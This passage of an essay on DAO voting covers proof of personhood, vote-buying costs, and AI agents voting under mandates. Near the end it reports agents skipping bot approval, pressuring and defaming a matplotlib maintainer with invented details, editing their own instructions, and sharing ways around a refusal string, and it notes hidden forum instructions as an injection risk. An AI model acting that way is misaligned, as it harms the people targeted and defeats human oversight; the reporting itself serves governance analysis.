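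The same article presents an alternative from Phil Windley, who writes about digital identity. He wants the state to endorse identities, so that public rules determine who may issue or revoke credentials and what happens when the system fails. This would make the issuer more accountable in a country with reliable courts. In other countries, a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, as Adler and colleagues warn. An online community with members in 40 countries would also have to deal with 40 governments.

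For voting, the more immediate problem is that people can sell a World ID after a genuine scan. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, cites reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese websites were offering verified accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30 each at one point. At that price, 101 accounts would cost $3,030. World gives people tokens for registering, so they have a reason to get an account even if they never plan to use it. By December 2023, the company planned to let people cancel an old ID and get a new one by returning to an Orb. This would make a purchased account less reliable, because the seller could cancel it.

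### How Idena verified people but lost control of their accounts

Idena is a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give every person one vote and an equal reward. It provides the most detailed evidence of what happens after a check has successfully established that each voter is one human being.

Everyone on Idena took the test at the same time, once every one to three weeks. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each showing one set of pictures in two orders. One order formed a story that a human would understand, and the other made no sense. Other participants had created the puzzles. An account gained a vote after passing two rounds and full "human" status after four. An exceptionally fast person might manage two accounts, or very rarely three, but Ohlhaver and colleagues base this limit on anecdotes.

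Idena also tried to stop people from selling accounts. It locked 20% of each account's rewards, and anyone with the account's private key could withdraw them by giving up the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked paying for an account that the seller, who could still have the key, would immediately empty and destroy. The buyer also had to find someone to take the next test.

These defences worked fairly well. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots succeeded in creating fake accounts up to May 2022, and that Idena limited the trade in accounts. But operators found they could pay people to keep taking the test. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team he had found more than 500 people who would do this for local currency. Some operators gave participants modified software that hid their private keys. An Indonesian operator later had more than 1,400 paid accounts,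 and an Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part.

The payments didn't have to be large. An account typically earned between $2 and $14 per round for perhaps half an hour of work, while Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at about $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. An operator who received $14 for each of 500 accounts and paid each person $2 would keep $6,000 per round before other costs.

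Idena's members decided in March 2021 to bring these pools into the open. An account could now officially join a pool, which needed only one computer for all its accounts and had only one vote. The change made pools visible but also more profitable. For a pool with *a* accounts, the profit per round went from

a(c + m − t − n) to a(c + m − t) − n

where *c* and *m* are an account's rewards for passing the test and for helping to run the network, *t* is the cost of the time spent on the test, and *n* is the cost of running a computer. If *n* is $1, a pool of 500 accounts now pays $1 per round instead of $500.

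Large pools, those with more than 15 accounts, grew from 22% of all accounts in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022.

| Group in May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Large pools | 61% | 70% | 2% |

Within the large pools, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and decided who received about 48% of the rewards. The three biggest controlled about 19% of accounts.

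The operators captured Idena's money but not its votes, because each pool had only one vote. Independent members still had a large majority, which they later used to change how the network paid rewards. If every account had had a vote, the 23 operators would have held roughly 40% of the votes, even though a human had passed the test for each account. A pool could also have released its accounts, which would have regained their votes after three rounds, but Ohlhaver and colleagues saw no operator try this.

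The evidence that operators held the keys is strong. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts and found accounts in the same pool acting at the same moment and sending their earnings to the operator. Payments between some pools showed that the 31 had only 23 operators. Whether most participants failed to understand the arrangement is less certain. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that they did partly from the absence of complaints and of advertising for legitimate key-holding services. The two operators who admitted paying people controlled about 14% of accounts. Coauthors Nikulin and Berman own Idena tokens, and Nikulin founded the project, but the findings reflect poorly on it.

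Whether the participants understood makes little difference to a ballot. The test established that a person was present for two minutes, but whoever held the key could use the account for the next few weeks. The reward also gave people with no interest in governing Idena a reason to register. A community that doesn't pay people to register avoids part of this problem, but an operator may still offer to pay them when a valuable decision comes up.

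Idena's success against bots is also becoming less relevant. In August 2022, Idena added noise to its puzzle pictures to make them harder for AI systems to recognise, but AI has improved greatly since. A community that copied the puzzles today might have to deal with AI agents as well as paid humans.

Ohlhaver and colleagues recommend giving less weight to people who tend to act together and more to proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree. This would reduce the influence of an operator whose 500 accounts always vote the same way, but also that of 500 friends who sincerely agree. The community would also have to collect information about who is connected to whom. They acknowledge the danger of surveillance but leave a full design for later work.

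### What it costs to buy verified votes

Even with perfect proof of personhood, an operator can outvote the usual 100 voters by paying 101 other members an assumed $20 each, or $2,020 in total. At the cheapest phone-verification prices, 101 false accounts cost about $8, so proof of personhood makes capture about 250 times more expensive, but the operator would still make almost $48,000 from a $50,000 grant.

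Capture could be much cheaper if any verified human can join and vote immediately, because the operator can then recruit strangers. Recruiting 101 strangers at $2 each, the low end of what an Idena account earned per round, would cost $202. Proof of personhood wouldn't detect this, since each stranger is a real person with one account. The community needs a separate membership requirement, such as a waiting period or some accepted work.

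Buying votes from real people also risks exposure. If each of the 101 sellers independently has a 1% chance of telling the other members, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 64%. If each has a 5% chance, it is more than 99%. These figures are optimistic, because sellers who know each other may all keep quiet. Still, this risk is a reason for a community to make reporting easy and to be able to delay payment of a grant while it investigates.

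**Secret ballots** work best against vote buying when they are "receipt-free", meaning voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. Suppose a quarter of the sellers take the $20 and vote against the operator. Every 100 purchases now produce 75 votes in favour and 25 against, a net gain of 50. The operator needs slightly more than 200 purchases, which cost over $4,000. If half the sellers vote against the operator, the purchases produce no net gain.

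None of this works if members hand their keys to the operator, who then casts the votes and doesn't need a receipt. Ohlhaver and colleagues make the same objection to a newer technique in which a voter proves that they have unrestricted use of a key. The proof rules out a key that software has locked to one candidate, but an operator who holds 101 unrestricted keys can produce 101 valid proofs.

**Re-voting** lets people replace their vote until the ballot closes, and only the last one counts. Estonia allows this in its online elections. If an operator watches a member vote, the member can change the vote later in private. The software has to hide that someone voted again, or the operator could check. Re-voting also helps a member who shared a key but kept a copy, although the operator can respond by voting in the last few seconds. To guard against that, a member could cancel the key in person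 and cast a final vote that nobody can replace online.

**Repeated checks** force anyone who bought an account to keep going back to the person who registered it. If the community checks members monthly and each seller wants $20 every time, controlling 101 accounts for a year costs $24,240 instead of $2,020. This does more to deter an operator who wants lasting control than one who needs a single ballot. Idena checked members more than once a month, and operators responded by renting people's time instead of buying accounts. Checking members as they vote would help more because the person who registered must be present, though that person could still be following the operator's instructions.

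A deposit that anyone with the key can withdraw makes people reluctant to share keys with strangers. Idena's locked rewards worked this way. The deposit protects less when the operator supplies the money or sets up the account, since the member then has nothing to lose.

For a valuable decision, the most useful combination is a secret ballot with re-voting and an in-person way to cancel a key. Members can still sell their votes, but buyers can't rely on the votes they buy.

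### The cost to legitimate members

Every check also keeps out some people who should be able to vote. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may struggle to keep one, and older members may find frequent checks confusing. Others will have lost their phone or be unable to get to a scanning device. A test at a fixed time excludes people who are asleep or at work.

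These errors can change a result without any attack. Suppose members would have voted 52 to 48 for a proposal, but five of its supporters can't pass the check. The proposal loses 47 to 48. The loss is likely to recur, because the same people will probably fail the next check. Before using the check in a binding vote, a community should count the members who start it but don't finish, and ask them why.

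Members may also stay away because they fear exposure. Someone who criticises their government under a pseudonym has good reason to avoid a system that asks for a passport at the start, even if the cryptography is sound. Adler and colleagues warn that their credentials don't stop other forms of tracking, such as recognising a person's browser. A dishonest website could also ask users to upload their identity documents by pretending that a credential needs renewing. The example community should avoid storing identity documents itself, since a leak would harm members long after the ballot.

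Repeated checks also take time. If 1,000 members each spend five minutes a month on them, they spend 1,000 hours a year in total. That is hard to justify for a vote on the colour of a logo but more reasonable for control of a $200,000 treasury, especially if only members who want to vote on spending have to complete the checks.

People who can't use the main method need another one, such as meeting two established members in person. Someone could then register twice, once by iris scan and once through a meeting. The organiser could compare the two lists, but only by learning more about the people on them. If few members need the alternative, accepting a handful of possible duplicates may be fairer than excluding everyone who needs it. The community can limit the damage by watching for a sudden rise in registrations through the alternative before an important ballot.

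### When members can rely on knowing each other

A small community may not need any of this technology. A group of 30 people has 435 pairs, and after a few meetings everyone may know everyone else, so a false member would have to fool them all. With 1,000 members the number of pairs rises to 499,500. Most members are then strangers to each other, and one person could belong to two local circles under different names.

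Personal acquaintance is enough to verify voters when the members have met offline, their circles overlap so that someone would notice a duplicate, and no single decision is worth the effort of deceiving them. Online messages can't replace meeting, even after years of friendly contact, because an agent can write them. Video calls are also becoming less reliable, since AI tools can imitate a person's face and voice. Larger projects can use the same principle, as Debian does by having existing developers check identities.

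Relying on members to vouch for people they have met favours those who live near other members or can afford to travel, and it lets a group of friends refuse someone they dislike. A community can reduce this unfairness by letting newcomers choose whom to meet and by requiring a reason for any refusal.

One advantage of personal acquaintance over credentials is that people can ask why a friend voted for a proposal, and they may notice if the friend has never heard of it. Idena's software couldn't distinguish a committed member from someone who took a test for $2 and never saw the account again.

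## Setting limits on agents that act for a member

A member who passes every check may still want an agent to cast their votes. The model rule requires a human to approve each vote unless the community's rules on delegates provide otherwise, so the community has to decide what those rules allow. An agent voting on a member's behalf adds no votes to the count, but the member's vote may stop reflecting what the member wants.

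### How much choice passes to the agent

| Role | What the agent does | What the member still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Condenses the proposal and the debate | How to vote |
| Recommending | Suggests an option | Whether to follow the advice |
| Filling in a ballot | Prepares the vote for approval | Whether to sign it |
| Standing mandate | Votes without asking, under earlier instructions | Whether to step in or end the mandate |

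Even a summary gives the agent some influence. If the summary leaves out that a $50,000 grant would go to the proposer's own company, the member may approve a payment they would have rejected. But no community could enforce a ban on summaries, because members read them in private.

The biggest change comes when an agent goes from preparing ballots for a member to sign to voting for her under a standing mandate. If she ignores her phone for a month, prepared ballots stay unsigned and don't count, whereas an agent with a standing mandate votes in every ballot held that month.

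In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed personal agents that would usually vote on a member's behalf without asking. The agent would infer the member's preferences from what they had written and said. If it was unsure how the member would vote on an important question, it would explain the question and ask. He argued that DAO members face more decisions, on more subjects, than anyone has time to study. Members can delegate to another person, but they then have little further influence, while a few delegates gain a lot. A personal agent would spare members the work without handing their votes to a delegate.

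This only works if the agent can represent its owner and can tell when it doesn't know enough to do so.

### Why matching the result isn't enough

Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, tested a voting agent by simulating its votes on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap and Arbitrum. For each proposal, the agent collected the text, the votes so far, forum comments and the results of similar proposals. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth and wrote a justification.

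The agent picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human who had voted at least five times. Capponi and colleagues also found that, on average, 91% of voters and 91% of the voting power had backed the same choice as the agent. They took this agreement as support for the agent's potential as a "representative" in DAO voting.

Most of the proposals were easy to predict, since on average 94% of the voting power backed the winner. The agent still matched 91.7% of results when it saw only information from before the vote, so it wasn't simply copying the leading option. But it matched only 54.2% of results on the 156 proposals where the winner had at most 60% of the voting power. Weighting the study's results for each type of proposal by the number of proposals of that type also puts human agreement at about 88%, which cuts the agent's lead over humans from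 16 points to about four.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the agent represented anyone, because it was instructed to maximise growth and wasn't given any member's preferences. Suppose the example community's 100 voters split 52 to 48, and an agent votes for all of them by choosing the winning side. It agrees with the result every time but misrepresents 48 people. If the same 48 lose every ballot, the agent never represents them.

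In a better test, members would choose before they see their agent's vote, and researchers would count how often the two match. The researchers should report close ballots separately, because a few wrong votes can change those results.

### What happened at Event Horizon

Event Horizon gave agents standing mandates to vote in real ballots. In September 2024, Arbitrum agreed to delegate 7,000,000 ARB from its treasury to Event Horizon's voting pool for a year. The pool was meant to give small holders a meaningful say. Its users voted among themselves, and the pool then cast its votes as a single bloc.

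Event Horizon predicted a few thousand voters but averaged 10 to 15 per proposal in the first six months. It concluded that voting was too much work and switched to agents in 2025. A user answered questions for less than two minutes, and the agent represented them "until told otherwise". Users could preview a vote or override it. Within two weeks, the pool had about 150 voters.

Event Horizon saw no special value in people casting votes themselves. It asked whether anyone would prefer 10 people voting manually to 10,000 agents that matched their owners' preferences 90% of the time. The answer depends on which way the agents err. Suppose 5,500 owners support a proposal and 4,500 oppose it. If the agents misread one owner in ten on each side, the proposal still wins, 5,400 to 4,600. If all 1,000 errors turn supporters into opponents, it loses, 4,500 to 5,500. The 90% figure was hypothetical.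 Event Horizon planned to follow up with users after votes, but it assumed that anyone who kept using an agent was satisfied with it, though some may have forgotten they had one.

A delegate who replied in *Event Horizon Updates* instead took the low turnout as a sign that ordinary users weren't interested in governance, even when they could influence 7 million tokens. The delegate added that giving an agent instructions didn't count as taking part.

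The pool was also an attractive target because each voter represented about 43,000 ARB, worth roughly $21,500 at the time, without buying any. Around the time of the switch, someone exploited a weak identity check to vote with false accounts. An attacker with 151 false agents could have outvoted 150 honest ones and controlled the pool. Setting up the false agents would have taken about five hours at two minutes each, if nothing had blocked them. Event Horizon admitted it couldn't be certain each agent had a separate human behind it. It monitored internet addresses, gave itself access to users' conversations with their agents and reserved the right to freeze suspicious groups. These measures made an attack harder, but they also let the company decide whose votes counted.

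Event Horizon offered to make the pool abstain whenever it was likely to decide a contentious ballot. This would have protected Arbitrum by letting the agents vote only when their votes would not change the result. Event Horizon also planned to have agents narrow many proposal requests to a shortlist, which would have given the agents influence over what members voted on.

The agents sometimes voted almost unanimously. At Scroll, another DAO, 160 of 161 Event Horizon ballots supported a software upgrade. The vote may be weak evidence about the agents, because people might also have approved a routine upgrade by a large margin.

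Accounts differ on how the project ended. Shreves writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that more than 200 agents processed over $204 million in votes before the Arbitrum delegation expired around September 2025. The community declined to renew it, which, according to Shreves, effectively ended the project. The $204 million probably counts the same tokens again in each ballot, since the delegation was worth only about $3.5 million.

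In May 2025, L2BEAT pointed out in its *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* that the original plan hadn't included voting by agents, and asked the Arbitrum DAO to reconsider. Members voted to cut the delegation from 7,000,000 ARB to 100,000, and an update in the proposal's discussion thread reports that the group holding the tokens had started to return the rest. The cut withdrew almost 99% of the voting power about three months before the delegation was due to end. Event Horizon supported the cut, and its own pool cast 189 votes for it and 25 for leaving the delegation unchanged.

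The pool also continued after its supposed end, and the project seems to have faded gradually. Goverland's *AGV*, a record of an Arbitrum council election, shows 385 votes in the pool between 27 November and 3 December 2025. Goverland recorded only two votes in a ballot that closed on 1 April 2026, and its *Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026) shows none a week later.

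The records better support Shreves's main criticism, that agents raised the number of votes without bringing in the people Arbitrum had wanted. SEEDGov, another delegate, asked in the proposal's thread who controlled the 187 active agents, given that barely 18 people had voted in December. Another participant there complained that members didn't know how the agents decided or what values guided them.

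### Whether agents know what their members think

On Habermolt, a public website, agents take part in debates on behalf of their users. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes 159 agents that had produced 2,404 opinions. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It looks for open debates at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. In each one, it writes an opinion and ranks statements that the group might adopt. A user can also direct the agent to a particular debate, and the agent then interviews them about that topic first.

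Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each debate were, with scores closer to 1 meaning more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote from general notes averaged 0.745, and those based on a topic interview averaged 0.649. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions started with the same phrase, although almost all the agents had substantial notes.

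These agents had judged they knew enough to speak for their users, but many seem to have written what the model would have said anyway. This is a problem for Buterin's design because it relies on the agent to notice when it should ask its user. The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may have more unusual views. Two similar opinions could also lead to different votes. Still, the result suggests that an agent should ask its user about the actual proposal instead of relying on a general profile.

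Interviews can also shape the views they are supposed to record. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an article by Low and Duys that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in July 2026, gives the example of a parent discussing a ban on social media for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban when asked about children's mental health, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Whoever writes the agent's questions can therefore influence the vote without recommending an option.

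Low and Duys at first expected correction by users to be a minor part of the system, but came to see it as the most important part. Habermolt sent each user a weekly email about the action most likely to misrepresent them, but it was still hard to get people to return. The debates had no binding results, so users had little reason to check. They might pay more attention if a $50,000 grant were at stake. Low and Duys also acknowledge that predicting someone's preference doesn't give an agent authority to act on it, and that people who leave the arguing to agents may get worse at it.

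### When 40 voters use the same assistant

Suppose 40 of the example community's 100 voters use one company's assistant. Each is a real person with one account, so they all pass a proof-of-personhood check. If all 40 follow the assistant, a proposal that the company favours needs only 11 votes from the other 60 voters.

The company could change a close result with much less control. Suppose it wants a proposal to pass, but members would reject it by 55 votes to 45 without the assistant's influence. The assistant's users would split in the same proportion, with 22 against and 18 in favour.

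| Share of the 22 opponents who switch | Votes that move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | Fails, 47 to 53 |
| 30% | 7 | Passes, 52 to 48 |
| 100% | 22 | Passes, 67 to 33 |

These shares are invented. A slanted summary might persuade a few people and a recommendation might persuade more. Under standing mandates, the assistant could switch all 22 votes unless members noticed and stepped in.

Even if the company doesn't intend it, an update to its model could make the assistant more favourable to a certain kind of spending, and the 40 votes would move together. Shared errors also remove much of the benefit of having many independent voters, as the jury calculation showed. An outsider might also exploit the assistant. Event Horizon's agents read forum discussions before voting, so a forum post with hidden instructions could have reached all of them.

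A community could limit how many votes pass through one supplier, but two suppliers may rely on the same model. Even a mix of models might not help much. On Habermolt, agents that users hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions had a similarity score of 0.747, almost the same as the score for the site's own agents.

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider suggests giving the whole community one agent that follows a written constitution. Members could amend the constitution, and a supermajority could overrule the agent. Schneider had doubted that AI systems could be neutral, because their training and design introduce biases, but now thinks a well-written constitution might compensate. Everyone would at least know which agent they depended on and could help instruct it. However, a faulty model would then affect the whole community instead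 of 40 voters. The design suits carrying out members' decisions better than predicting their votes.

### What a verified human behind an agent proves

According to Biometric Update, World's AgentKit lets a person with a World ID extend their proof of personhood to an agent without revealing who they are. A ballot could use this link to enforce one vote per person. If Ana runs ten agents, she still has one vote as long as the software counts the people behind the agents.

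The link doesn't show that Ana belongs to the community, has heard of the ballot or agrees with her agent's choice. It also can't show whether she sold her World ID, or whether 40 properly linked agents use the same assistant. At Event Horizon, a reliable link could have shown how many people were behind the 187 agents, but it wouldn't have resolved L2BEAT's objection that the DAO had never agreed to let agents vote.

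ZeroBiometrics says its product ZeroSentinel links an agent to a verified owner and to the permissions that person has granted, including their scope and duration, and can revoke the agent's certificate. The company sells ZeroSentinel to businesses, but a voting mandate needs the same record of owner, scope and duration. "Vote on spending under $5,000 until 31 March" is much easier to check than "represent my interests". If the agent exceeds those limits, the community can question the verified owner, but verification doesn't show that the owner considered a particular vote.

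Read-only access is safer than either kind of link. The agent can read proposals and forum posts but has no key, so only the member can vote. If someone tricks the agent, it can give bad advice but can't cast a ballot. The limit has to be technical, because an agent that holds the member's key could vote even if told not to. Read-only access rules out standing mandates, so it does less for members who don't vote because they are tired of signing. A member could also secretly give the agent a key, and the resulting vote would look like any other.

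### Rules for mandates

A community that wants the safest arrangement should stop at read-only advice. If the example community wants to allow standing mandates for routine business, it could add these clauses as an exception to its ban on software that votes:

1. Each human member has one vote, however many agents they run. The member can replace an agent's vote until the ballot closes.
2. Each mandate covers one member's vote. Nobody may pool mandates and cast the votes as a block.
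3. A mandate expires after 90 days unless the member renews it.
4. A member must personally confirm any vote on spending above $5,000, an election or a change to the rules. Without confirmation, the agent must abstain.
5. Members whose agents fill in or cast ballots must disclose the supplier and the underlying model. The community publishes the totals for each.
6. Nobody may buy or sell a mandate, or offer a reward for one.

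Pooling votes lets a narrow majority control everyone else's. At Event Horizon, 76 of 150 agents could have directed all 7 million tokens, including the share of the 74 who disagreed. With separate mandates, the count would have been 76 to 74.

Expiry limits the number of votes cast by agents whose owners have stopped paying attention. Suppose 5% of the assistant's remaining active users lose interest each month. After a year, about 18 of the 40 votes would come from such agents. With renewal every 90 days, at most about six would. Event Horizon saw lasting mandates as an advantage, because each honest agent that kept voting raised the number of false accounts an attacker would need. But a forgotten agent protects the community only if it still votes as its owner would want. Renewal should therefore include a few questions about recent ballots, since a single click would show very little.

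The fourth clause specifies when a member must be asked, so this doesn't depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. Requiring confirmation could reduce turnout in the most important ballots. If only ten of the 40 agent users confirm their votes on a $50,000 grant, 70 people vote, and an operator needs 71 false accounts to outvote them instead of 101. The 30 missing votes would have helped only if the agents had opposed the operator. To keep members from confirming out of habit, the software should ask for their own choice before it shows the agent's.

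Publishing the number of votes to be cast through each assistant lets members see how much they depend on one supplier without revealing how anyone voted. If 40 of 100 votes will come through the same assistant, members could require personal confirmation even for a small payment. People who use AI only for summaries would not have to disclose it, because nobody could check.

A bought mandate is more dangerous than a bought vote. The buyer can require the seller to use the buyer's own agent, which weakens a secret ballot just as handing over a key would. A single $20 payment would also buy the member's vote in every routine ballot for 90 days. The ban should also cover indirect payments, such as free tokens for choosing a particular assistant. A free assistant is harder to judge, because its supplier may only want customers or may expect to profit from the votes.

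## Testing and enforcing the rule

A community with several safeguards can still be cheap to capture, because an operator will use whichever route the safeguards leave open. Members can look for that route by planning an attack on their own rules and working out what it would cost.

### How to audit the rules

1. List every right that affects a decision. Besides voting, this includes starting ballots, accepting work, editing the list of members, counting votes and holding the keys to the treasury.
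2. For each right, trace every way to get it. An operator might buy it, rent it, earn it, win it in an election or take over the account of someone who has it.
3. Price the cheapest path, in days as well as dollars, and compare it with what the operator could gain.
4. Add one safeguard and start again from the top, because it may create a new right or make a different path the cheapest.

A test that lists only the right to vote can badly overestimate the price of gaining influence. If the example community counts reputation points, outvoting the usual voters' 8,000 points takes 801 accepted contributions, or about $400 at 50 cents each. But suppose 500 points also bring the right to review other people's work. An operator then needs to spend only $25 on 50 good contributions before its accounts can approve each other's work, so the true cost is about a sixteenth of the first estimate.

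The next table shows what it costs to outvote the 100 people who normally vote, or the 60,000 tokens normally cast. The rental price and the payments to existing members are assumptions.

| Voting rule | Path | Cost | $200,000 treasury as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | Buy 60,001 tokens | $60,001 | 3 |
| One vote per token | Rent them at 1% of their value | $600 | 333 |
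| One vote per account | Verify 101 accounts with the cheapest phone numbers | $8 | 25,000 |
| One vote per verified human | Recruit 101 strangers at $2 each | $202 | 990 |
| One vote per verified human | Pay 101 existing members $20 each | $2,020 | 99 |

The cost of capture under token voting is therefore $600, however expensive the tokens are to buy.

Starting from one vote per account, the members could add safeguards one at a time and price the attack again after each.

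| Latest safeguard | Cheapest path | Cost | Most that one win can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone check | 101 false accounts | $8 | $200,000 |
| Proof of personhood | 101 strangers at $2 each | $202 | $200,000 |
| 90-day wait before voting | The same strangers, paid on joining and again at the ballot | $404 | $200,000 |
| Vouching by two members who have met the newcomer | 101 existing members at $20 each | $2,020 | $200,000 |
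| Spending limit of $5,000 per ballot | The same members | $2,020 | $5,000 |
| Secret ballot, in which a quarter of the sellers vote against the buyer | 204 existing members at $20 each | $4,080 | $5,000 |

The waiting period adds little protection, because strangers can wait as easily as anyone else. Even with the last safeguard in place, an operator who won would still be $920 ahead. But if each of the 204 sellers has a 1% chance of exposing the attack, the chance that at least one does is about 87%, so the attack would probably lose money. The auditor should then look for attacks that bypass the ballot, such as bribing the one volunteer who can edit the list of members.

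### Counting blocs instead of addresses

An audit shows whether an attack would pay. To see whether one may already be under way, members can look at who votes together. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, treat voters with closely aligned interests as a single bloc and measure how evenly tokens are spread across the blocs. Their framework allows several formulas. The simplest, called min-entropy, depends only on the largest bloc:

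entropy = −log₂(tokens in the largest bloc ÷ all tokens)

The result is 0 if one bloc holds everything, 1 if the largest holds half and 2 if it holds a quarter.

In theory, two voters belong to the same bloc if they would gain from the same outcomes across a set of ballots. People with almost nothing at stake form their own bloc, which Fábrega and colleagues call the "inactivity whale". Nobody can observe what voters stand to gain, so in practice Fábrega's team estimates it from voting records. They list each member's last ten votes as yes, no or abstain, then use a standard algorithm to sort the lists into three groups by similarity.

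Suppose ten addresses in the example community hold 6,000 tokens each. If each address counts separately, the largest share is 10% and the entropy is 3.32. Now suppose the records show that six addresses voted identically in all ten ballots, three others voted alike, and one voted differently from the rest. If each bloc counts as one holder, the largest has 36,000 of the 60,000 tokens, or 60%, and the entropy falls to 0.74. Six independent holders would have to agree to win a ballot if every address had a different owner, but one operator may control all six addresses in the largest bloc.

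Splitting the 36,000 tokens among 600 wallets would leave the result at 0.74 as long as the wallets kept voting alike. Fábrega and colleagues prove this in general, assuming that all of one person's accounts have the same interests.

The figures for Uniswap show how far the two approaches can differ. By holdings alone, it takes 28 holders to form a majority. But the average entropy was 0.74, which corresponds to a largest bloc of about 60%, enough for a majority on its own. That bloc may consist largely of people who didn't vote, so its size isn't proof of a conspiracy.

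To test the measure, Fábrega and colleagues compared Uniswap's preliminary polls with its binding votes. They expected more agreement in the binding votes because members had already discussed the proposals. As expected, entropy was lower in the binding votes (0.66) than in the polls (0.78). This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one DAO and different people may have voted in the two rounds.

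To calculate the measure, a community needs to know every voter's balance and how they voted, or that they didn't vote, in about ten ballots. A fully secret ballot makes this impossible. Some systems hide votes only until the ballot closes, which preserves the data but also lets a vote buyer check how the seller voted.

The grouping can err in both directions. Friends who sincerely agree look like one operator, and a run of uncontroversial security fixes makes everyone look aligned. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving votes on these fixes less weight or leaving them out. An operator can also hide by having its accounts disagree in nine ballots it doesn't care about and vote together in the tenth. Sorting voters into exactly three groups also distorts the result, because 100 people with 100 different voting records will still end up in three blocs. A low figure therefore justifies investigating,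 but it is never enough to remove anyone's vote.

### An agent that disclosed itself and one that didn't

Wikipedia editors dealt with two suspected agents in March 2026, and only one of them cooperated. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles flagged TomWikiAssist's writing on 6 March. TomWikiAssist then disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw. One editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding, and the agent went silent. Another blocked the account, which had no approval to run as a bot. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent later said it had skipped approval because the process was slow.

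Blocked accounts can usually still post on their own talk page. Several days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on its talk page what the account was for, and the agent replied at length and named its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent then wrote a complaint accusing that editor of incivility and harassment, and asked others to file it because the block prevented the agent from doing so. In response, an administrator blocked the agent from posting on the talk page as well.

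The agent kept posting elsewhere. In *The Interrogation*, a post on its blog, it called the block fair but objected that editors had asked who ran the account instead of discussing its edits (TomWikiAssist, 2026). The post didn't mention the complaint. On Moltbook, the agent told other agents how to get around the string.

The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, was partly responsible for this publicity. Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, had given the agent a general direction and let it choose and publish articles without review. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that he called the ban an overreaction and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about it. The editor the agent had accused also found code records indicating that Jacobs had changed the software between the two uses of the string.

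On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The Wikipedian describes an account that made AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies. Such proxies route traffic through ordinary home connections, which makes an operator hard to block by internet address. The account went quiet and administrators blocked it, but they had no operator to question, and whoever ran it could have returned under another name.

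Editors stopped both accounts, so they didn't need a confession to issue a block. TomWikiAssist's disclosure gave them a clear breach of the bot policy and a person to hold responsible. Both accounts had also written enough text to make experienced readers suspicious. An undisclosed agent that only voted would have given editors much less evidence.

### Pressure from outside

After Scott Shambaugh closed an AI agent's patch for matplotlib, the agent attacked him, putting more pressure on one person than TomWikiAssist did. Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, and the patch had no such person behind it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, presented invented details as fact and published about 1,100 words on his supposed insecurity. It later apologised but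 kept submitting patches to other projects.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. By their own account, they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had neither told it to attack anyone nor read the post before it was published. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually told it to reply without checking back first. The agent's instruction file included the line "Don't stand down", but the operator didn't know when that line had appeared, and the agent could edit the file. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

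Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh also found that the account was active around the clock for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This pattern suggests automation but can't show who chose the target.

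A community can't stop a blocked agent from publishing elsewhere, but it can protect its moderators by issuing refusals in the name of a group, giving the reason once and agreeing not to argue with the agent. It should also keep the agent's posts after blocking it, since they may be the only evidence of what it did. Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the account in place for this reason.

### Evidence and false accusations

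Without a confession, moderators must rely on clues such as writing style, activity at all hours or wallets first funded by the same source. Even a good test can produce mostly false accusations when agents are rare. Suppose a test catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of humans. Among 1,000 humans and 20 hidden agents, it flags 18 agents and 20 humans. In a ballot with 100 humans and 101 agents, the same test flags about 91 agents and two humans. Moderators should therefore trust its flags more when other evidence already points to an attack.

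The amount of evidence required should depend on how serious the consequence is. One clue is enough to ask a member a question or delay a payment. Removing a member's vote should require at least two clues that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. A moderator's impression of someone's writing style and a result from detection software don't meet that standard together, because both rely on the same text.

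Tricks such as the Claude string are weak evidence. A person might happen to log off just after someone posts the string, and an operator can change the software to ignore it. The string can also affect bystanders. Shambaugh found that chatbots often refused to research his case, and readers of his blog blamed strings that people had posted on the agent's pages.

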